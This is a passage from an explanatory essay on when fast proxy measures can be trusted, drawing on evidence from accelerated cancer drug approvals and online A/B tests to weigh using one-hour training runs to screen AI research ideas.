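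They disagree mainly about what to do while that evidence is missing. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, got the drugs early. Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life, and three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Only 45% of the patients received a drug with a proven survival benefit for their disease. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That cost was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

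Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* gives a higher estimate of 263,000 years of life gained from approvals between 2006 and 2022. The company sells cancer drugs, but its estimate differs from Naci and colleagues' mostly in how many patients it covers. As *The accelerated approval program for oncology drugs* explains, the higher estimate covers about 911,000 patients, so the average gain is 0.29 years per patient, compared with 0.43 in theirs.

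The concentration of benefits in three approvals may be the most useful result for research generators. A fast signal can be worth using even if most of the ideas it favors are worthless, as long as it also finds the few that are very valuable and the failures do little damage. Failures did more damage in cancer care, where patients took the drugs and Medicare paid for them, than they might in AI research, where a failed training idea may waste only one larger run.

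The standard of proof for a surrogate should depend on the decision it informs. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the German standard for judging whether a surrogate can replace survival or quality of life in a drug assessment. A surrogate counts as highly reliable if the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper end is 0.70 or less. A company that is only choosing which ideas to test next can reasonably use a proxy that would fail this standard.

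### Evidence from online platforms

Online companies have compared many more early and late results than medical researchers have, and their experience is more encouraging. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most said that an effect rarely changes sign between a short experiment and a long one. Microsoft had reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

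The best systematic evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* covered 1,098 versions of the product and found that conclusions drawn from 14 days of data matched those drawn from 63 days about 95% of the time.

However, that figure has to be read together with the index's record on successful changes. As described earlier, 79% of the improvements it identified were confirmed at two months, and it found 65% of all the improvements seen by then. All three figures would fit if about one version in ten was a real improvement:

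| | Improvement at two months | No improvement at two months |
|---|---|---|
| Index predicts an improvement | 65 | 17 |
| Index predicts no improvement | 35 | 883 |

The two measurements agree on 948 of these 1,000 versions, or 95%, but a rule that always predicted no improvement would agree on 900. Most of the agreement therefore comes from changes that brought no improvement, and a generator needs to learn from the changes that did.

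Reversals do happen, and the experts expected them with changes to content quality, aggressive efforts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. When Facebook switched off several quality controls for a random group of users, including its clickbait filter, the number of posts they saw had risen by about 0.4% after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube gave less prominence to "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

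Effects change in size over time more often than they change in sign. A badge that Pinterest used to draw people back raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. When the music service Pandora changed how many advertisements it played, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that public, systematic evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, because few companies run long experiments and those that do tend to reserve them for major changes.

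### How far this carries over to research ideas

Netflix's early and late measurements recorded the same quantity for the same users of the same product, and the early data covered 22% of the full period. By contrast, a one-hour run covers about 0.05% of a three-month run and uses a much smaller model.

The experts generally trusted a surrogate only within one class of experiments, and they expected simple early measures to do worse for new products and radical changes. This matters for research generators because research ideas differ from one another more than most website changes do. A single batch may include a new optimizer, a new data source and a new model design.

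Even if reversals are rare among all ideas, they can be common among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 2% of ideas help a one-hour run but harm the full-scale model, and that these ideas score two standard deviations higher on average than the others. If the company keeps every idea that scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average of the other ideas, it keeps 1% of those other ideas and 37% of the harmful ones, so about 43% of the ideas it keeps will be harmful.

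The platforms' experience still helps predict which ideas will reverse. Clickbait increases activity now but reduces it later. A training change can likewise speed up early learning but slow later learning, so the company has a reason to distrust its one-hour score even before it has any full-scale results.

### Conditions that favor fast signals

A fast signal is less risky when the company can easily undo decisions based on it. A mistake in the one-hour scores wastes one run if the company uses them to choose ideas for a medium-sized run, but it influences every later idea if the company uses them to train the generator. The same score may therefore be good enough to plan next week's experiments but not to train on for 100 rounds.

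Later checks make a large difference if the company has the budget for them. In the opening example, the company could use two-fifths of its budget for 40 one-hour runs and the rest for full-scale runs of the three best ideas. The proxy then only has to get some good ideas into the top three, because the full-scale runs pick the winner. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected value is about 1.65, compared with 1.25 for 100 one-hour runs alone and 1.16 for five full-scale runs alone. The combination beats five full-scale runs at any correlation above about 0.2.

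The company should rely on the proxy most in hypothesis classes where it has already compared early and final results. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a tool for online experiments that scores how reliable an existing proxy is and looks for groups of users for whom the proxy fails. The company could similarly look for hypothesis classes in which the one-hour score fails and send ideas from those classes straight to larger runs.

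Varied proxies also help because, like the members of a good ensemble, they make different mistakes. Scannell and Bosley found that requiring ideas to pass a second test could lower the success rate if that test largely repeated the first and predicted the outcome poorly. Less similar tests work better, but fewer ideas pass all of them, so the company has to screen more ideas. For the one-hour runs, a separate test of late stability would probably add more than a second run with a different random seed.
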